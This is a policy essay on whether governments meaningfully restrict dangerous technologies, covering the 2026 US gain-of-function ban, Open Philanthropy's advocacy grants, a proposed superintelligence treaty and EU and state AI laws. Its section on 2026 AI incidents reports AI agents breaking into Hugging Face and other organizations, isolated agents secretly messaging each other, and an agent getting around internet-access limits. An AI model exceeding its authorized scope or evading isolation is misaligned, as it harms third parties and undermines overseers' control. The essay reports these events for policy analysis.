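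The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy by almost eleven months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20 and came out on July 28. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that is capable of seriously harming society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, infect new species or resist treatment. An experiment that made a deadly bird flu spread between mammals would clearly qualify.

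If a project might produce one of these results, a new independent board must examine it before an agency can fund it. Scientists whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

This policy is much stricter than the earlier ones, but it still relies on researchers to classify their own work. The board may audit "up to 25%" of the declarations that a project is safe. If a scientist makes one false declaration a year and any audit would expose it, the chance of being caught within five years is 76 percent when the board audits a quarter of declarations (1 − 0.75⁵) and 23 percent when it audits one in twenty. Enforcement therefore depends on staff and money that the policy does not guarantee.

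Agencies had until mid-October to set up the board and until mid-November to issue detailed rules. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. The projects flagged in 2025 were still on hold in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

A related measure took even longer. In May 2025 Trump had also ordered new rules on synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order from companies or make on desktop machines. The policy was due in August 2025 but appeared on November 5, 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, explains that federally funded scientists must buy from approved suppliers, who check customers and screen for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The federal standards agency must enforce them but isn't assured of enough money to do so. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening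 policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend screening to customers without federal funding.

### Whether politics spoils the test

By the end of 2026, the United States had banned federal funding for the kind of research Soares had expected it to keep supporting. This is strong evidence against the claim that governments never restrict dangerous research after a disaster. But the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began, and an AI disaster might leave much less time to act. The ban also doesn't cover privately funded American research or research in other countries.

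The causes were largely political. Kennedy, the health secretary, and Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, claim that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the COVID-19 virus. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) argues that the evidence increasingly favors an animal origin and that no scientific evidence for a laboratory leak has emerged. It also describes a letter of November 18, 2026, in which Bhattacharya suggested that a journal retract an influential paper on the virus's natural origin. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson, who strongly supports the new policy, credits the NIH's new leadership for it.

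Ignoring the ban for this reason would be unfair to Soares's critics. Governments nearly always act through politics, and a law restricts a laboratory just as much when the politicians who passed it were angry. A warning can therefore lead to limits on a technology even if officials misunderstand it.

The evidence fits Bensinger's version of the argument better. There is little sign that effective altruists brought about the ban. Other outsiders, such as Ebright, had campaigned for years and got results only after an election brought sympathetic people into office. In the British challenge trials, campaigners also wanted something that an official with a budget already favored.

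The ban also falls short of what Soares meant by a sane response. He wanted governments to stop dangerous experiments and invest in defenses, but the administration that issued the ban had canceled hundreds of millions of dollars of mRNA vaccine work. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban's broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding which experiments are dangerous.

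These objections also suggest that gain-of-function research was a harder test than Soares believed. Its defenders had little money at stake, but they included a professional society, prominent virologists and, if Ebright is right, some of the officials who were supposed to enforce the rules. Olson's theory predicts that small, organized groups like this can resist a measure whose benefits are spread over the whole public. Failure on this test in 2022 was weaker evidence of hopelessness than Soares thought, although AI companies have similar advantages and far more money.

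The 2026 ban may not last, because it comes from the executive branch, which can remove it without a vote in Congress. A 2022 law bars HHS from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens by foreign institutions in countries of concern, but it is much narrower than the ban. Earlier executive policies were short-lived. Officials lifted the 2014 pause after three years, and Trump replaced Biden's policy before it took effect. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create a permanent review board, but none has become law.

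### The AI incidents of 2026

A warning about AI came in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and OpenAI was testing how well these ones could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In August METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

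On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. These incidents did far less harm than a pandemic, but in them AI systems attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack.

The table lists the main official actions that followed the breach. It leaves out New York's law on frontier AI, the European Union's postponement of some of its AI rules, and the DNA policy, because they were already under way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, appears only because people might mistake its investigation for a response. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

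| Date in 2026 | Official action | Response to the incidents? | New legal duty for AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 11 | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach | Yes | No |
| September 25 | The United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and further talks | Possibly | No |
| September 29 | Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord | Probably | No |
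| September 30 | An FTC official confirmed an investigation of several AI companies | No, already under way | No |
| October 4 | Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" | Probably | No |
| October 5 | The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk | Probably | No |
| By November 23 | A White House task force made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks | Probably | No |

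The accord covers internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the term "self-police" in Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) is accurate. It was still a change for Trump, who had said two weeks earlier that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

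The task force's recommendations, which Newsroom America lists, citing a think tank's update, could matter more. Companies would have a financial reason to prevent damage by their agents if Congress made them pay for it, but a recommendation alone does not create that liability.

The Chinese channel is harder to judge. It came out of a summit that also dealt with trade and military matters, so the incidents may not have caused it. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by letting the two governments exchange information quickly, but only if both use it.

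### Telling a real response from a symbolic one

A real response makes a company do something it would otherwise avoid, gives someone outside the company the power to check, and imposes a penalty for refusing. It also has a budget and outlasts the news coverage. The gain-of-function ban meets the first three conditions for federally funded scientists, though its budget and durability are doubtful. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but companies can legally ignore them.

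By this standard, the official American response to the AI incidents was almost entirely symbolic as of late November. That gives Soares some support, but the breach was less than five months old and had killed nobody, while the restrictions on gain-of-function research took years and followed more than a million American deaths. Inquiries and voluntary agreements can also lead to laws. The evidence for his view would be much stronger if nothing binding had followed by the end of 2027, or if Congress failed to act after an AI system had killed people.

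The companies moved faster. OpenAI paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents got around limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a much broader pause on work with its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests.

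These pauses fit Soares's preference for companies over governments. One of his readers suggested in 2022 that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in policy. The pauses also changed what the companies did, and shelving a finished model probably cost OpenAI a lot of money.

But each company chose what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run, and the agent got around its internet limits less than three weeks later, so the August pause had evidently not solved the problem. Among OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic released a new model on September 22 and Google announced one on September 30. A company that pauses alone loses customers to those that don't, so it has reason to keep its pause short and to want rules that bind everyone. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national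 safety rules. On the day he signed the voluntary accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

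## Open Philanthropy's policy grants outside AI

While Soares and others were losing hope in government, effective altruism's largest funder was paying for campaigns to change American policy on prisons, housing, interest rates and immigration. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff clearly did not think all policy work was futile. If they held back on AI policy, they may have doubted that governments could handle AI in particular, or had reasons unrelated to government competence.

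### Paying for likely failures

Open Philanthropy's staff spent several years looking for causes that were important, neglected and tractable (Open Philanthropy, 2017). An important problem does great harm, a neglected one has few other funders, and a tractable one is likely to improve with money and effort. The staff judged tractability field by field, and in 2014 Open Philanthropy said it had become interested in criminal justice because of its "unusual political tractability."

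Open Philanthropy could consider work tractable even if it was unlikely to succeed. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the organization would support work with more than a 90 percent chance of failing if the expected benefit was high enough. He considered a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths as good as one with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, because both prevent 500 deaths on average. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution and may have saved enough lives to make up for a great many failures.

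A funder needs many grants for this to work. If each has a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 35 percent chance that ten independent grants will all fail (0.9¹⁰), and it takes 44 grants to have a 99 percent chance of at least one success. Such low odds also make poor judgment hard to detect. This funder would have a 12 percent chance of twenty straight failures, compared with 82 percent for a much worse funder whose grants each have a 1 percent chance of success.

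### Criminal justice reform

Open Philanthropy's largest policy program outside AI aimed to reduce the number of Americans in prison. Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn to run it in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* reports more than $130 million in grants over six years, plus about $50 million to turn the program into a separate fund, Just Impact, in November 2021. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, counted just under $200 million in all. Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021) gives a figure of more than $250 million, which includes grants by other donors whom the staff had advised.

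The staff valued preventing a year in prison at $50,000 and a year in jail at $100,000, and wanted benefits of at least 100 times the cost. A $1 million grant therefore had to prevent at least 2,000 years of imprisonment. The staff also discounted for the chance of failure and for others' share of the credit. If a campaign had a 20 percent chance of success and its funder deserved a quarter of the credit, the campaign would have to prevent 40,000 years of imprisonment if it succeeded, equivalent to freeing 2 percent of America's roughly two million prisoners for a year.

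By 2019 Open Philanthropy had concluded that the best global health charities did about 1,000 times as much good as they cost. Cockburn estimated in 2020 that the figure for her program was about 250, which met Open Philanthropy's earlier standard but not the new one. She thought the true figure was higher.

Sempere estimated how much each program spent per additional year of healthy life. His estimates were about $8,160 for sweeping prison reform and $245 for malaria nets, a 33-fold difference. He estimated $837 for a campaign to close Rikers Island, a New York jail, which was close to his $690 estimate for giving cash to very poor people.

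His first figure for sweeping reform was $76,000 per healthy year, but he accepted a correction from readers. He had averaged the price per year across many possible outcomes, which gives far too much weight to those where the money achieves little. For example, if $1 million has an even chance of buying 10 healthy years or 990, the average of the two prices is about $50,000 per year, but the money buys 500 years on average, at $2,000 each.

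All of these figures depend on guesses. Sempere assumed that a year in prison was as bad as losing 0.2 to 6 years of healthy life, and that spending $2–20 billion would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of success. His main estimate also left out any effect on crime. *Reasonable Doubt* (Roodman 2017) introduced a review of that question commissioned by Open Philanthropy. Sempere summarized the review as finding that imprisoning slightly more people does not reduce crime, because those imprisoned commit more crimes after release. He doubted that this would hold for very large reforms.

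Prison numbers do not show whether the program worked. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the number of state and federal prisoners fell by about 15 percent in 2020, but mostly because of the pandemic. Open Philanthropy said the program had contributed to "some notable wins" and attracted other major donors. Five of those donors committed $39 million to Just Impact.

Sempere's best criticism is that Open Philanthropy gave about half the money after its staff had concluded that other causes were better. He suspected that the funders' progressive politics played some part in the choice of cause, but staff told him that their early cost estimates, the chance to learn and the prospect of influencing other money mattered more. The program ended because malaria nets did more good per dollar, not because politicians had proved unable to carry out reforms.

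### Housing

Many American cities forbid apartment buildings on most of their land, which raises rents. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), many academics in the early 2010s blamed these rules for high housing costs, but almost nobody was campaigning against them. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, began making small grants to the new YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement in 2015. The program's 44 grants total more than $20 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Land Use Reform*. California YIMBY, which lobbies the state legislature, received $2 million in 2019 and $3 million in 2023, each over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *California YIMBY — General Support (2019)* and Longterm Wiki's *California YIMBY — General Support (2023)*.

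A successful campaign to allow more housing can be very cheap for what it achieves, because private builders pay for the homes once the law allows them. In October 2025 California's governor signed Senate Bill 79, which permits apartment buildings near major transit stops even where local rules forbid them. California YIMBY had supported two similar bills before it. One died in committee in 2018, and the other failed in the state senate in January 2020. Anyone who had judged the campaign after only two years, as Soares did with gain-of-function research, would have called it a failure.

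Coefficient Giving says in its letter that its grantees "led the charge" on Senate Bill 79 and New York City's 2024 zoning reform, and that the two will allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. Its *Housing Policy Reform* uses more careful wording for several other reforms, describing them as successes its grantees "have been involved in."

Crediting a funder with a law requires an estimate of what would have happened without the money. Suppose a law would lead to 100,000 new homes, and a $5 million campaign raises its chance of passing from 50 to 60 percent. The campaign is responsible for 10,000 homes on average, at $500 each. If the law would otherwise have passed three years later, the campaign is responsible only for getting those homes built three years sooner. If other donors would have replaced half the money, the funder deserves even less credit.

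Separate claims of credit also cannot simply be added up. If a bill needed the support of all five groups behind it to pass, each group can truthfully say that it made the difference, and five funders could each report the whole law to their donors. Open Philanthropy deducted for shared credit in its prison formula to prevent this, but it makes no such deduction in its published lists of successes.

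### Interest rates and jobs

From 2014, Open Philanthropy also paid groups to persuade the Federal Reserve to worry less about inflation and more about unemployment. Its *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy* lists 40 grants totaling more than $26 million. One recipient was Fed Up, a campaign that the Center for Popular Democracy ran with 24 other unions, think tanks and progressive groups. The $750,000 grant to Fed Up was a clear case of hits-based giving, because staff thought it would probably not affect interest rates at all but would have very large benefits if it did (Open Philanthropy, 2015).

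The Fed moved in the direction the campaign wanted. In August 2020 it announced that low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise interest rates, and that it would let inflation run somewhat above 2 percent after periods when it had been lower. Berger said the grants "might've played a small role" and called the change a big win. Inflation passed 9 percent in June 2022. The Fed dropped its tolerance for higher inflation in 2025.

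*Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*, a 2022 essay, argues that grants made in 2021 contributed to inflation. Its reasoning is that the campaigns either influenced policy and did harm that year, or had no influence and were not a big win. But, as the essay allows, a campaign could have done good while inflation was low and harm later. The argument works better as a rule for consistent accounting. A funder that claims a small share of the credit for the Fed's policy change should accept a similar share of the blame for what followed.

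The inflation was hard to foresee. Forecasters surveyed in May 2021 saw only a 0.5 percent chance that it would exceed 4 percent that year, though the essay cites an econometric paper from the same month that gave a 32 percent chance of inflation above 6 percent in 2022. The staff member in charge of the program replied that a central bank always risks too much inflation at some times and too much unemployment at others, and that Open Philanthropy was re-evaluating the work. Open Philanthropy says it later closed the program with final grants, including $500,000 to the Center for Popular Democracy and $2 million to the German think tank Dezernat Zukunft.

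### Immigration and the Abundance and Growth Fund

The immigration grants were smaller and did not require action by Congress. Open Philanthropy gave $1.1 million to the Talent Mobility Fund, which helps skilled workers and researchers use existing visas, after an earlier grant in October 2023. An increase in these visas would be weak evidence that the grants worked, since employers also turn to them when other visas run out.

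In March 2025 Open Philanthropy announced an Abundance and Growth Fund of at least $120 million over three years, which took over the housing work. The fund supports policy changes that would speed up economic growth and scientific progress, and it planned to spend about as much every six months as the housing program had in its first 44 grants. It is too early to judge the fund's results, but Open Philanthropy probably would not have expanded its policy work this much if a decade of experience had convinced it that governments don't listen.

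| Program | Period | Amount | What grantees wanted from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 2013–21 | About $200 million | Imprison fewer people |
| Housing | From 2015 | More than $20 million before the new fund | Allow more homes |
| Interest rates and jobs | 2014 to about 2022 | More than $26 million | Tolerate more inflation to reduce unemployment |
| Skilled immigration | From 2023 | $1.1 million in one grant | Admit more people on existing visas |
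| Abundance and Growth Fund | From 2025 | At least $120 million planned | Remove obstacles to growth and research |

### What it paid for in AI policy

Open Philanthropy also funded AI policy in these years. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, lists 37 grants since 2015 and classifies 22 of them as almost entirely for AI governance. One of the 22 supported work by Robin Hanson, the founder of Overcoming Bias. The largest, $55 million in 2019, created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. That grant exceeded the recorded totals for housing and macroeconomic policy combined.

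Open Philanthropy's grants to California YIMBY and Fed Up funded campaigns for changes the groups had already decided on, while most of its AI money went to research, training and advice for officials.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI policy grants, explained this mainly by "sign uncertainty," or doubt about whether a policy would do good or harm. Strict rules in America and Europe, for example, might reduce the danger or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He illustrated the effect with a $1 million grant that has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. Adding a 20 percent chance of 100 units of harm reduces the average to 20. If benefit and harm of the same size are equally likely, the average is zero, however large the potential benefit.

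He added that the organization had no concrete list of goals, because its expectations about their effects kept changing. Few people in AI policy shared its concern with the most powerful future systems. The 2026 letter likewise says that the organization's early AI work suffered from a shortage of both talent and "strategic clarity."

### Why AI was different

The lack of an agreed proposal explains the pattern best. Housing campaigners knew they wanted cities to allow more homes, and economists had already done much of the research. Nobody had done the equivalent for AI. Open Philanthropy announced in a May 2023 newsletter that Muehlhauser had published 12 tentative policy ideas for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Its later grants included $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which it said was partly to promote AI as a political issue. The order of events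 fits this explanation, but politicians had also become much more interested in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Fear of causing harm also seems to have been a real reason, though it did not stop every risky grant. Longterm Wiki's *Center for Popular Democracy — Fed Up Campaign (2018)* records that in 2018 the staff gave Fed Up another $1.2 million even though they had become "less confident" about what interest rates should be. They thought the campaign would be useful in the next recession. The risks may have seemed more tolerable because a central bank can raise interest rates again, while a mistake that sped up dangerous AI might be irreversible.

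A shortage of experts is a less convincing explanation on its own. Housing also had almost no campaigners in 2015, and Open Philanthropy funded some. But in AI it needed people who could work out what to campaign for, which takes longer than organizing supporters of a known reform. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, said that the organization had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that it could not do some useful things.

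There is little sign that Open Philanthropy's staff thought government could not cope. Muehlhauser's 2020 post opens with a success, the Nunn-Lugar program of 1991. Two foundations paid for a study of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, its authors briefed senators, and within weeks the senators had built support for a law that helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser writes that the long-term problems of AI "may be intractable until a later time," but he gives this as a reason why others had not taken them up. The lack of public criticism is weak evidence, because an organization that wants to advise officials has good reason not to call them hopeless in public. Open Philanthropy's spending is better evidence, because giving $55 million to a think tank that advises the government would make no sense if officials could not use good advice.

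The successes outside AI are still weak evidence of how well governments would regulate it. Most of the reforms in the table require officials to cut back on something, such as refusing building permits or imprisoning people, and cutting back takes far less skill than inspecting advanced AI systems. But advocates can plan around a government's weaknesses. In *ICYMI*, Employ America, one of the groups that Open Philanthropy had paid to work on economic policy, blames weak state capacity for discrediting the programs that governments used in the 2020 recession. The group responded by setting out to design better ones.

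## Whether AI is easier to ban than to regulate

A government that lacks the skill to inspect advanced AI systems might still be able to stop companies from building them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, responded to the fear that regulators would not understand AI well enough to write good rules. She replied that "obstruction doesn't need discernment." Making a technology work well takes detailed knowledge, she argued, but ignorant rules slow things down every day, usually by accident.

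On this view, the usual complaint about the FDA, that it blocks useful work, is a reason for hope. If the agency could keep capable laboratories from testing for COVID-19 in February 2020, a similar agency could presumably keep a company from training a dangerous model. Grace's example is strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She writes that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Those deaths don't measure the ban's harm, because nobody had brought a vaccine to market even two decades after it ended. But the example suggests that one cautious regulator can hold back a field for a long time.

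The FDA can block a drug by doing nothing, because a company needs its approval before selling one. An AI agency without that power would have to act to stop a model. The comparison therefore supports a rule that forbids large models unless an agency approves them, but it gives little reason to expect officials to notice a dangerous model and step in. Blocking sales also doesn't always keep a product from people. Thalidomide reached some American patients even though the FDA had not approved it for sale.

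### The proposed treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops the idea. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign this version first and other countries would join later.

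Both drafts limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Countries would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. They would also prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. By 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, ten times the limit for new models.

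Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them running perfectly would reach the training limit in

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years. Someone who stayed just within the hardware limit could not secretly train a large model quickly. But the same chips would reach the limit on further training in 73 days, or in six months at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. It would therefore be harder to stop people from secretly improving existing models than from making new ones.

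### Passing, monitoring and enforcing

A ban could be easier than regulation for politicians to pass, for inspectors to monitor, or for governments to enforce against violators.

Some supporters of a ban base their case on monitoring and enforcement rather than politics. If the United States and China agreed to keep developing AI in approved ways, each would need to know what the other's data centers were computing, not just where they were. They would also have to agree on safety tests, but no existing test can show that an AI system will stay under control, and each country would favor tests its own systems could pass. A country that quit the agreement would already have the chips and models for dangerous work and could start within days. Under a ban that dismantled the chip factories, a country that cheated would first have to rebuild them, which would probably take years.

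This is a strong argument for a complete ban, but MIRI's plan would keep monitored data centers running, so inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

A ban is also almost certainly harder to pass. Suppose a ban would remove 90 percent of the danger but has a 5 percent chance of passing, while a regulation would remove 20 percent and has a 50 percent chance. On average, the ban removes 4.5 percent of the danger and the regulation removes 10 percent. Someone can therefore agree with the ban's supporters about enforcement and still prefer to work on regulation. If a crisis raised the ban's chance of passing to 12 percent and left the regulation's unchanged, the ban would be slightly better.

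### Technologies that governments have stopped

Grace, much like Ngo in his exchange with Yudkowsky, lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power and human cloning. The table adds two cases in which governments restricted a product that companies were already selling.

| Technology | What governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and Germany in 2023 | Both stopped producing it, while other countries kept building reactors |
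| Human cloning | Dozens of countries outlawed cloning to produce a baby | No confirmed birth |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Every UN member joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol | Use fell by about 99 percent |
| Strong encryption | The United States restricted exports until 2000 | The software spread abroad anyway |

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a rich democracy can give up a working technology. Reactors are large and few, so the government could easily tell whether companies had closed them. But Germany replaced much of the lost electricity with coal power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

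Human cloning is weaker evidence, because few people want it. A country that allowed cloning would also gain little for decades, until the cloned children grew up, whereas an AI company can profit from a better model within months.

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for an AI treaty. It listed particular chemicals, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later added money to help poorer countries comply. But governments began by agreeing to cut the main chemicals by half, and moved to a near-total ban as companies developed substitutes. Monitoring was also unusually easy because the chemicals collect in the air, whereas air samples would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

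The American rules against exporting strong encryption failed because software is easy to copy. Foreign programmers wrote strong encryption of their own, and supporters of one American program exported its code as a printed book. In the 1990s American companies could generally export web browsers only with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student with a network of computers found such a key in under four hours. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption made for export.

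A ban is much more likely to work before a company has trained a dangerous model than afterward. Training a large model takes rare equipment and a great deal of electricity, but anyone who gets a copy of the finished model can make another.

### Defining what to ban

Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a court could not confirm that a system met this definition until it was too late. The piece calls for limits as exact as those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The nuclear examples are imperfect, because inspectors use the 8-kilogram figure to plan their checks, not as a legal maximum, and the treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force. Exact limits are still a good idea, though. The book's draft treaty sets them and would treat any unauthorized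 training above them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

A computing limit is exact, but it goes out of date as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. MIRI would let a technical body lower the limits over time, and would also restrict research that could "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance." Officials would have to decide which research that covers. The American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research requires similar judgments.

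The lawyer would prefer to ban specific abilities, perhaps including systematic deception or an AI's ability to copy itself without help. Such abilities are a better measure of danger than the amount of computing, but officials would need reliable tests for them, and companies could train models to pass those tests. A government that cannot judge an AI's abilities could still enforce a very low limit on computing, though this would also stop a lot of harmless work.

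### Rival countries and companies

The usual objection to slowing down is that a less careful country would take the lead. Grace replied with a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 point. If either country builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which both lose 10. If there is no disaster, a country that built alone takes 10 from the other. When the other country holds back, building is worth

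−1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 9 − 20*p*

and holding back is worth zero, so a country should hold back if *p* is above 45 percent. When the other country builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so it should build too unless *p* is above 90 percent.

Grace assumed a 50 percent risk, at which each country does best by copying the other and an agreement could hold with little policing. But she also reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, a country that cheats alone gains 7 points, so the agreement holds only if the expected punishment outweighs that gain. Grace invented the payoffs, as she says, but they still show that a treaty needs much less enforcement if governments already believe that AI is extremely dangerous.

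MIRI's proposed punishments range from sanctions to targeted military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. Such threats might deter a small country but would be reckless against a nuclear power, so the plan depends on the United States and China both wanting it. If they did, they could track the hardware fairly easily, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs.

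AI companies would fight a ban harder than they fight modest rules, since it would end their most valuable work. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that even California's law on advanced AI lost some safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. But voters who oppose data centers may not support a treaty with China.

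A limit on new training would also leave existing models in use, so governments would still need rules for them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were already capable of serious attacks, and people can make a finished model more useful by giving it better tools.

### Europe's bans and duties

The European Union's AI Act allows a rough comparison of bans and regulation, because it forbids some practices and imposes detailed duties on other kinds of AI. The banned practices include social scoring and indiscriminately collecting facial images to build databases. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document them and summarize their training data. "High-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet a longer list of requirements.

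| Part of the AI Act | When it applies | Steps taken by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | National authorities share enforcement, but some countries were still setting them up |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Formal requests for information |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet in force |
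| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent | December 2, 2026 | Questions to app stores and other services the same day |

The original bans took effect sooner than the high-risk duties, which the EU postponed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. A ban on collecting facial images needs no technical standard, but enforcing it still needs an authority. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes Germany's enforcement system as newly established in November 2026, 21 months after the original bans took effect.

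Enforcement moved quickly for general-purpose models. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed.

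The unit that evaluates models under the EU AI Act has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is small for checking the world's largest AI companies. An open letter that Uuk summarizes warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The bans also have exceptions. Employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, for example, except for medical or safety reasons. The law forbids companies to sell or use the banned systems but not to develop them, so a similar ban on superintelligence would apply too late, after it had been built. The Commission's guidelines were still in draft when the ban on intimate images took effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission sent its questions that day under a different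 law, the Digital Services Act, which sets detailed duties for online platforms.

Europe's AI bans have so far taken effect more punctually than its most complicated requirements, but the record does not show that officials enforce them better. The number of companies involved may matter more than the rule's simplicity. One central office can question the few companies that make the most advanced models, while a ban on reading workers' emotions applies to every employer in 27 countries. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of both bans and regulation, because a ban on the largest training runs would also apply to only a few companies.

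### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure over prohibition, and none of their laws limits how capable a model may be. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws built on transparency, published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and calls this the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) supports California's approach but says the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

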